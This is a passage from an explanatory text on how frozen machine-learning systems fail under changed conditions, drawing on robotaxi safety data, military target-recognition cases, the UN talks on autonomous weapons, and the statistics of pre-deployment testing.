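Waymo's staff also took part in both studies, and the adjustments for location and unreported crashes involve judgement. Human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that crashes less than average may still crash more than a sober, attentive driver. The study by Kusano and colleagues covered ordinary streets but not freeways, where several of the later failures occurred. Deaths are so rare per mile that comparing death rates takes far more driving than comparing injury rates. These objections do not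 easily explain a gap of around 90% in injury crashes.

A driverless car can have a low average failure rate and still fail repeatedly in rare conditions, because those conditions account for few of its miles. To use invented rates, a robotaxi could be ten times safer than a human driver on ordinary roads but a hundred times more dangerous near lane closures.

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
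|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.99% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Near lane closures | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |
| All roads | 100% | 4.0 | 0.5 |

In the example, the robotaxi's overall crash rate is about 88% lower than the human rate. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. Over that distance, robotaxis with the example's crash rate would crash once a week, and human drivers would crash eight times. A robotaxi would crash near a lane closure about every five weeks, often enough for the public to notice a pattern.

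The average also depends on where the cars drive. If the company expanded to routes where one mile in 200 was near a closure, the robotaxi's rate would rise to 5.4 crashes per million miles with no change to its software, while the human rate would stay at about 4.0. A crash record from one set of roads is therefore limited evidence about crash rates on another, just as a test under P is limited evidence about performance under Q.

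Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. This may be true. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had met and how often human drivers pass them illegally. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on human drivers before it decided on the first recall, but the filing does not include them.

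## Target recognition in weapons outside its training conditions

Unfamiliar scenery and weather can mislead a target-recognition system, as they can a driverless car. The system also has to cope with people who are trying to defeat it, such as soldiers who hide their vehicles. If it mislabels a bus full of civilians as a troop carrier, the result may be an attack on the bus.

### From sensor image to proposed target

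Suppose the vehicle detector is aboard a reconnaissance drone. The camera records light or heat, and software steadies and rescales the picture. The frozen model then draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a category and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, while another program calculates the object's position on the ground. The system may also compare that position with maps, data from other sensors and lists of protected places such as hospitals. The operator sees a small picture labelled "tank", with a confidence score and coordinates.

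Changed conditions can cause errors at any of these steps. Fog lowers the image's contrast before the model receives it. A parked tank may be obvious in a thermal image at noon but almost disappear at dusk, when its metal and the surrounding soil are briefly at the same temperature. New terrain changes the background the model has to separate the object from. Netting hides features the model learned to recognize, a decoy imitates them, and a burnt-out tank may keep enough of them for the model to label it as a working one.

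A change in viewing angle can almost eliminate a visual feature. A ten-metre missile standing upright appears 8.7 metres long (10 × cos 30°) to a camera pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal, but only 0.9 metres long at 85 degrees. A model trained on the first view may rely on a long upright shape that is barely visible in the second.

The viewing angle also affects the estimated coordinates. A drone 1,000 metres up, with its camera pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal, places an object 1,732 metres ahead. If the camera mount has slipped by one degree, the estimate can be wrong by about 72 metres. At 80 degrees, the same slip changes the estimate by only about 18 metres. The 2021 Popular Science article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical distance error of this kind that moves a crosshair from a tank to playground equipment.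 Retraining the recognition model would not fix that error, because the model's label was correct.

### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One in December 2021, describes a well-known military example of a confident failure. An experimental program had performed well on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The US Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90%.

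The gap between 90% confidence and 25% accuracy is more dangerous than the low accuracy alone. Under the earlier rule for abstaining, a right answer gains 1 and a wrong answer loses 4. A confidence of 90% implies an average gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the program answers. At an accuracy of 25%, the true average is 0.25 − 3 = −2.75. An equally inaccurate program that reported 25% confidence would have abstained.

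Simpson's account does not show which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. He gave neither the number of test images nor a definition of "accurate". An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing if the program had to choose among four types of missile, but could be far better than guessing if it had to find missiles anywhere in a wide landscape. The program was also experimental, and vision models have improved a great deal since 2021. The test is good evidence that this kind of failure happens, but it gives little indication of how often it happens in fielded systems.

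Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to give up on AI for finding targets.

### Project Maven in new theatres

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects in drone video and satellite images. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that the accuracy of its algorithms, which were trained on desert scenes, fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine, it was between 10% and 30% before retraining. These are the closest public cases to the example of a desert-trained detector working in a northern winter.

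Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to a 2026 Air Force Times report based on Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

None of these percentages has a clear public definition, and the definition matters. Suppose a valley contains 100 tanks, and a system reports 40 objects as tanks, of which 30 are. It found 30% of the tanks, but 75% of its reports were right. An army that reads "30% accurate" might conclude that seven in ten strikes would hit the wrong thing, when the system's actual weakness is missing most of the tanks. A system with the opposite weakness makes many reports, few of them right, and so endangers bystanders.

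The comparison with human analysts is incomplete because fog also hides vehicles from people. A fair test would give Maven and the analysts the same foggy images. The figures from the Philippines and Ukraine do not isolate the effect of terrain, because the season, vehicles and camouflage also differ. All these figures describe Maven before retraining or as it was by 2024, so they do not measure its current accuracy.

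According to the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, the New York Times described Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed but also reported that the project had helped Ukrainian forces find the enemy.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The changes in the first two cases came mostly from geography and equipment, but in a trial by DARPA, the US military's research agency, people changed the conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre recounts the trial in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. The system, part of a programme called Squad X, had to warn a squad of approaching people. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot without being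 detected.

All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and the DARPA official Phil Root recalled, "You could hear them giggling the whole time." One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he advanced. The training data contained people walking, and none of these approaches looked much like walking.

Eight successes are limited evidence. If the attempts had been independent, a system that caught 31% of such approaches would have missed all eight about one time in twenty. They were not independent, because some Marines worked in pairs and all had spent six days getting to know the machine. The account also gives no detection rate for people who walked up normally on the seventh day, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tricks from any general weakness in the detector. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result did not represent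 what AI could do even in 2023.

The trial does show that an opponent may need very little to fool such a system. The Marines had no access to the model's weights and no special equipment, but they guessed correctly that the system depended on how a walking person looks.

### When the opponent chooses the shift

A frozen model does worse under covariate shift when the inputs it tends to get wrong become more common. Snow can make those inputs more common by chance, but an enemy has a reason to choose them deliberately.

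For instance, a detector might miss every tank with cut branches across its turret and no others. If those tanks make up 2% of the test set, the miss rate looks excellent. But if the enemy learns of the weakness and puts branches on 80% of its tanks, the detector will miss 80% of them, even though its weights haven't changed. High average accuracy in past conditions gives little protection against an enemy who can choose the conditions in which the detector does worst.

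An enemy can find such a weakness by watching which of its own vehicles survive, examining a captured drone, or testing disguises on a public model that may have learned similar features. Popular Science describes two civilian demonstrations. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition model classified the apple as an iPod. The article suggests that a robot clearing explosives might miss a bomb labelled "soccer ball".

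Disguising a vehicle takes work, however. Branches also have to hide it from heat sensors and human observers, and soldiers have to replace them whenever the vehicle moves into different terrain. A system that combines radar, heat and visible light makes every disguise harder. But the enemy has the advantage of being able to experiment while the frozen model does not change, and a disguise that works will keep working until the model's users notice and field an update.

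Data for preparing target-recognition models for unfamiliar conditions are scarce. According to the Defense One article, a company that builds driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to obtain. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and almost nothing from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures generated from real ones. These can add new weather and angles if the developers know what the object looks like from those angles, but they cannot show features that an enemy has kept hidden.

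### Jamming and identical copies

Jamming is a major reason for giving drones machine vision. A small drone near the front may lose its radio link in the last part of an attack, but software that tracks a target the operator has already selected can guide it the rest of the way. The tracker only has to find the same object in the next frame, which is easier than deciding what the object is. Smoke, a tree or a similar vehicle nearby can still make it switch to something else.

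Vision can also replace satellite navigation. According to the Kyiv Independent, a source told CNN in 2024 that some Ukrainian drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could strike within metres of the planned point despite jamming. Because such a drone recognises the ground rather than the target, it would be vulnerable to snow or destroyed landmarks but not to camouflage on a vehicle.

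The 2026 evidence from Ukraine is mostly about who makes the strike decision and includes little about accuracy. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to reporters for the Air Force Times article said it always leaves the final decision to a human operator to protect civilians. This policy does not show how often, once the link is lost, the tracking software ends up on the object the operator chose.

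Jamming that cuts a drone off from its operator can also delay updates to its model, because the drone cannot send back pictures of a new disguise or receive new weights while out of contact. If it is programmed to abandon the attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so its owner has a motive to let it continue alone. The drone then operates without supervision in contested areas, where the enemy is also most likely to have changed the scene.

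Using many drones gives less protection against recognition errors when they all run the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model mistakes a certain kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. If 100 drones each had a separately developed model with independent errors, about one drone would make the mistake on average, and it would be practically impossible for all of them to make it. If all 100 use the same weights, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every drone makes the mistake wherever that vehicle appears. Robotaxis in a fleet also share errors, but their operator can take them off the freeway.

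### Failures that are certain but unforeseen

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data used to develop and test it. The battlefield will always vary more than any sample, because war is harsh and changeable and the enemy interferes. Some failures are therefore certain, but nobody can predict which ones. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns".

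Serious errors can be almost certain to occur during a campaign even when nobody can predict which ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 unusual combinations of light, weather, objects and damage would each cause a serious error, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of arising during the campaign. No planner would prepare for any one of them, even if someone could list them all. But about six should occur, and if they are independent, the chance that none does is only about 0.25%.

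Soldiers can guard against a failure more easily if it appeared in testing. Popular Science gives the example of a camera known to mistake trees for civilians, which its operators would learn to double-check. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and no test included radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

The argument is strongest for systems that operate widely and for a long time. A weapon that its owner uses twice, against warships on the open sea, may never fail in an unforeseen way. "Impossible to anticipate" is also too strong for many failures in this field. People could have predicted that a desert-trained model would have trouble in Ukraine, even without knowing which vehicles it would miss. Holland Michel's claim that autonomous systems are unique in this respect is also debatable, because people in war often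 make mistakes that nobody expected.

The legal rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. An image lacks much of the information needed to apply this rule. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and then went back to civilian use. The correct classification of the same image changes with the bus's use, which is concept drift, and better image recognition cannot solve it. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to prohibit those that target people. It doubts that a machine could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

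Responsibility is harder to settle. Holland Michel asked in Popular Science how accountability could be guaranteed if a system has "unknown failure points that nobody could have anticipated with existing testing techniques". Commanders can foresee the kind of failure even when they cannot foresee the specific error, and they usually know whether a system has been tried in the terrain where they are about to use it. They can therefore be held responsible for the decision to use it there, though it may seem unfair to punish them for an error that no test revealed. This argument is weaker if the system was used entirely within its approved conditions and failed anyway, since everyone involved may then have acted reasonably.

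### Comparing machines with people

People also attack the wrong targets. The analysts in the Maven comparison were wrong 16% of the time, and a ban on every weapon that makes unforeseen errors would have to include those that soldiers aim themselves. A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it may well do better than a person in conditions that its developers have tested thoroughly. If so, refusing to use it in those conditions could lead to more civilian deaths.

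How much this reply proves depends on the share of work that falls outside the tested conditions. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time within them and 25% outside, and an analyst is right 84% and 70% of the time. The two are equal when

0.95(1 − s) + 0.25s = 0.84(1 − s) + 0.70s

where s is the share of cases outside the tested conditions. The solution is s = 0.11 / 0.56, or about 20%. Below that, the machine makes fewer errors overall, and above it the analyst does. An opponent who learns what the machine was trained on can push s upward.

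Using the machine in familiar conditions and the analyst elsewhere would be better than relying on either alone. But someone would have to know which conditions currently apply, and the program in the Air Force test did not indicate this. Even if the two had equal error rates, the machine's errors could affect more decisions, because an error in shared weights can recur across a whole front, while one analyst's misjudgement usually affects only a few decisions.

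### Human approval of targets

The usual safeguard is that a person must approve each target before an attack. Its value depends on how many of the wrong proposals the person catches. Let p be the share of the system's proposals that are right, a the share of right proposals that the reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong ones that get through. The share of approved targets that are right is then

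p × a / [ p × a + (1 − p) × b ]

The table assumes that the reviewer approves 95% of the right proposals.

| Situation | Proposals that are right | Wrong proposals approved | Approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 90% | 30% | 97% |
| Changed conditions, same reviewer | 25% | 30% | 51% |
| Changed conditions, reviewer trusts the system | 25% | 80% | 28% |
| Changed conditions, reviewer has other evidence | 25% | 2% | 94% |

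A reviewer who catches enough errors in familiar conditions may miss far too many once the model has degraded, even if the reviewer is just as careful. The last two rows differ only in how the reviewer handles wrong proposals. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred picture as the model, with a label and "90%" confidence beside it, has little basis for disagreeing, while one who also has a second sensor, a report from the ground or a few hours of earlier video can reject almost all the errors. People also tend to accept a machine's answers too readily, which is called automation bias, and months of correct answers are likely to strengthen this tendency.

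Some errors are also difficult to notice. In an American military experiment in 2025, AI tools drew up attack plans, and an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the tools made subtle mistakes, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. These were planning errors rather than recognition errors, though a reviewer faces the same difficulty when a proposed target is plausible but wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Luke Cropsey recommends narrow uses, in which operators still have a good idea of what the result should look like and can check the system's work.

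The pace of modern targeting leaves little time for careful checks. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* cites an Air Force goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour with the help of AI. If a team of 20 had to approve that many, each member would have 72 seconds per target, which is enough time to look at a picture but not to seek evidence from other sources.

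Human approval also covers only what the system proposes. If the model overlooks an ambulance parked beside a launcher, the reviewer may receive a correct report of the launcher and no mention of the ambulance. A person can also make the mistake, as when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car in Austin that a bus was not loading children. Human approval is still worth having. By the figures above, it can remove nearly all of a degraded model's errors when the reviewer has time, separate evidence and a working link, but reviewers tend to lose all three together in war.

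### Outdated records and the Minab school

A strike can hit the wrong target even when target recognition has not failed. On 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. More than 170 people died, most of them pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times reported that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible.

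The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the error at the school to an ageing target database and to the military missing a note that the site was a school. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, and a replacement was years behind schedule. The school became an example of AI error because US forces used Maven and other AI tools heavily in that war.

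An outdated record and a frozen model both apply old information to a changed world. A new photograph of the site, showing a playground, might have been enough to correct the record, but a frozen model with the wrong representation can still mislabel a new photograph. Clerks can also correct one database entry without changing the others, whereas retraining a model may change its answers for all inputs. Better image recognition would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to recheck the site.

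AI could still have made such an error more likely by increasing the number of targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one record in 1,000 were out of date in a way that mattered, that error rate would cause about 13 wrong strikes. Staff who process hundreds of targets a day also have less time to find the outdated records. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times report, mentions that software could help by comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and flagging contradictions.

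### Reliability and predictability in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. An expert group drafts the text and adopts it by consensus. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group's latest report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

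Reliability and predictability, both at issue in the talks, are easy to confuse. A system is reliable if it keeps performing well in the conditions for which it is approved, and predictable if its users can tell how it will behave. A frozen model that mistakes every snow-covered truck for a tank is unreliable in snow, but it is quite predictable once its users know about the error. The unforeseen failures in Holland Michel's argument are problems of predictability.

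The December 2025 *Rolling text*, a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It calls for measures against automation bias and bars a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That would favour frozen models, or at least models whose learning cannot significantly change those parameters.

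By July 2026 the draft had become stricter. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and asked for tests in realistic and variable environments. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability and reliability.

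The requirements were dropped in the final session, and the group adopted its report on 4 September. Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours in a closed meeting removing safeguards, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The deleted passages included the requirements that systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and one that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post relied on three unnamed sources and documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions.

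A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but it had not appeared by late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026).

In November, the CCW's review conference had to decide whether to begin negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers the technology. Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). On 21 November, the conference instead told the expert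 group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

The Swiss presidency of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Supporters of the deleted requirements can propose them again when the group meets, but any single state can block them under the consensus rule.

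## What testing before fielding can establish

Diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the UN draft, but armies still have to decide whether a system is reliable enough to field, and companies must decide the same about robots and cars. Their main evidence is a record of trials, which supports a claim about one set of weights, under the conditions of the trials, for one definition of failure.

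A detector's miss rate depends heavily on whether misses are counted per picture or per tank. A detector that misses a tank in half of all pictures would still find it at least once in five pictures 97% of the time, if the misses were independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

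### What a clean record shows

Imagine that a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

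The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 pictures come from 30 flights, and the detector tends to get all the pictures from a flight right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%. When weapons are expensive, testers can run only a few live trials. Twenty successful shots out of 20 are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

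A clean record also means less if the developer gets many attempts. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 20 versions with this failure rate, and each one gets fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

For very rare failures, the number of trials becomes enormous. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover

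3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which is 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

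Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in autumn 2025, a fleet would drive 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But those miles come after release, and Waymo updates its software along the way, whereas the calculation assumes one unchanging system.

### Conditions that the trials left out

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Let u be the share of deployment that falls in untested conditions, and f the failure rate there. After n clean trials, the limit on the overall failure rate is

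(1 − u) × 3/n + u × f

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on a system's failure rate in the tested conditions is about 0.1%. If 5% of deployment falls in untested conditions where 70% of attempts fail, the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 3.6%, which is 36 times as high. More trials in the tested conditions would barely lower this limit, because failures in the untested conditions alone contribute 3.5%. An opponent who raised the untested share to 20% would raise the overall failure rate to about 14%.

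Even a small change that testing didn't cover can greatly reduce a model's performance. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. They beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed them after slight changes to the track. The drones' victory was evidence about their performance on one track only. A policy trained on many tracks would probably have lost less of its advantage.

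One can sensibly expect a model to perform worse in deployment than in testing, but deployment can also be easier than the test. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, conclude that performance in real scenarios is "necessarily lower" than test results suggest, because a data set is finite and the physical world often has unbounded possibilities. This is too strong as a rule, since one of the street-scene classifiers that Koh and colleagues tested did slightly better on pictures taken outside the daytime than on a mixture like its training data.

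### Estimating how much is still unseen

The share of untested conditions, u, is usually a guess, but a log of past operations can improve it. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 logged situations into types and find that 200 of them belong to a type that occurs only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next situation is of a new type at

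200 / 10,000 = 2%

The reason is that a record removed at random from the log has a 2% chance of being one of the 200 whose type appears in none of the other 9,999. The next record after those 9,999 would therefore have had about a 2% chance of being a new type. If a frozen model fails in 70% of new situations, those situations add about 1.4 percentage points to its failure rate.

The estimate holds only while the environment stays the same, so engineers cannot use a log from the desert to estimate how often new situations will arise in a forest. It also depends on how they sort the records into types. If the types are as broad as "truck in rain", few will be rare, but if they also specify the truck's colour and the angle of the sun, almost every situation may be the only one of its type. The useful distinctions are those that affect whether the model fails, and engineers may not know them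 in advance.

Types of surprise that occur only once are also a sign that fixing problems one at a time will be slow. Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make cars safe enough if the surprises come from a very long list of rare events. The table compares two imaginary towns in which a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average.

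| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of the same kind | 10,000 miles | 100 million miles |
| Surprises in 100,000 test miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds that engineers find and fix | 10 | About 100 |
| Share of surprises that remain | Almost none | 99.9% |

In town A, the log contains each kind of surprise about ten times. In town B, nearly every surprise in the log is the only one of its kind, so the Good-Turing estimate would reveal the problem. Koopman concluded that cars also need a way to detect novel situations, so that they can stay safe without a specific fix. Real roads probably fall between the two towns. A single fix can also cover many kinds of surprise. For instance, a car that learns to avoid fallen ladders may also avoid fallen planks.

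### Correcting for changed frequencies

Sometimes deployment differs from testing only in how common each condition is. Testers can then correct the result without any new trials, by multiplying the loss on each test example by the same ratio that developers use to reweight training data:

R(f, Q) = average of [Q(x) / P(x)] × L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

For example, a test set might contain 900 daytime pictures, of which the detector gets 1% wrong, and 100 night pictures, of which it gets 8% wrong. The ordinary error rate is 1.7%. If 60% of the pictures in deployment are taken at night, each night picture gets a weight of 6 (0.6 / 0.1) and each daytime picture a weight of about 0.44 (0.4 / 0.9). The corrected error rate is 5.2%. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points compared with 0.4 for the original, because it depends mostly on the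 100 night pictures.

As with training data, reweighting fails where P is zero, because there are no examples to reweight. If a tenth of the deployment pictures show fog but no test pictures do, and the other deployment pictures keep the same mix of day and night, the overall error rate can be anywhere from 4.7% to 14.7%.

Reweighting also assumes that night pictures in deployment look like the night pictures in the test and that their correct answers have not changed. Before fielding, Q is a forecast, because an army may not know which season it will fight in.

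### Varying the conditions on purpose

Testers can add missing conditions to the trials instead of waiting for them to occur. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists categories of factors to consider: weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly units. Each category contains many factors, and the guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. It also warns that tests in ideal conditions lead people to overestimate a system.

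Combinatorial testing keeps the number of trials manageable by covering small combinations of settings. Ten factors with four settings each have about a million full combinations (4¹⁰), but 30 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. These trials would reveal a detector that always fails when there is both snow and a low sun. They could easily miss a detector that fails only when there is also camouflage netting, because 30 trials contain at most 3,600 of the 7,680 possible triples. A single trial of each pair can also miss a failure that happens only some of the time.

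Testers can vary only the factors they have thought to include. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts how six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications as they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The aircraft's software apparently couldn't handle the sudden change of date. Tests that varied only the weather, terrain and targets would not have found the fault. It was in ordinary program code rather than a learned model, but tests of learned models have the same limitation.

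### What simulation adds

Simulators can produce dangerous and unusual conditions cheaply. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could examine a system in trillions of scenarios. With so many runs, the rule of three would give a minute failure rate, but only for the simulated world. For the real one,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of trials that succeed in simulation but fail in reality

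Testers can estimate how often the simulator wrongly predicts success by repeating real trials in it. If they repeat 100 real trials and find no such error, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. Even a trillion simulated runs without a failure then show only that the real failure rate is below about 3%, assuming that the 100 trials represent deployment. After enough simulated runs, one more real trial can lower this bound more than another billion simulated runs can.

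A policy trained in the same simulator used to test it may have learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. If so, tests there will overestimate its performance more than that of other policies.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for inputs that make the system fail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, names several techniques for this. In fuzz testing, a program generates random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, testers compare similar systems and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault.

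Differential testing can work without labels, because two models that give different answers to the same question cannot both be right. If they disagree on a share D of the inputs, their average error rate is at least D/2. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds disagreed on 51% of pictures of objects in unusual settings, so their average error rate on those pictures was at least a quarter. The method misses every error that the models share, and these may be most of the errors if the models learned the same shortcut from the same data.

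A search for failures can prove that a weakness exists, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness will cause errors in deployment. If testers find 40 pictures that fool a detector, the number depends on their skill and patience as well as on the detector. If they find none, they can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, because they did not draw their inputs from deployment.

People who try to defeat a system find weaknesses that ordinary trials miss. In the DARPA trial, the Marines exposed in one day a weakness that six days of walking in front of the camera had not revealed. Wood points out that testing of military systems is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them.

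### Declared operating conditions

Every method leaves some conditions untested, so an honest claim has to name the tested ones. A claim for the vehicle detector might read: "With these weights, in daylight and dry weather, over open desert, at viewing angles of 20 to 50 degrees, it misses fewer than 1% of tanks of the listed types, with 95% confidence." For road vehicles, engineers call the declared conditions the operational design domain.

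The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. Testers can measure reliability by sampling from the given conditions, but they cannot measure robustness in general, because nobody can draw a representative sample of all other conditions.

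A developer could make almost any claim true by excluding the conditions in which the system fails. Wood imagines the maker of the F-22 hiding a software error by keeping the aircraft away from the International Date Line. This would work only until the aircraft was needed there in a war. He argues that harsh reactions to test failures encourage this kind of concealment. Buyers therefore need to know both the failure rate under the declared conditions and how much of the intended work those conditions cover.

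The declaration also gives little protection if the system keeps running outside the declared conditions. Ordinary instruments, such as a clock, a satellite receiver, a thermometer and a gauge on the camera mount, can check some of the limits. They do not depend on the model's representation, so they still work when the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. A simple check of the sensor type and viewing angle could have stopped the Air Force's experimental program before it reported 90% confidence in its answers about missiles.

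Other limits are harder to check. Jamming can disable the satellite receiver, and no instrument measures whether the enemy has introduced a new decoy. Detection scores catch some unfamiliar objects. Conflicts between sources can also be a warning, such as when radar detects a large metal object where the camera model reports a bush, or when a robot's arm does not move as predicted.

An imperfect check can still prevent most failures. In the example with 3,000 clean trials, suppose a monitor detects nine out of ten untested situations and stops the system. Only 0.5% of attempts would then go ahead in untested conditions, and failures would fall from 3.6% to about 0.45% of all attempts. But the system would also leave 4.5% of its tasks undone, plus any that the monitor stopped by mistake.

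### What the Pentagon requires

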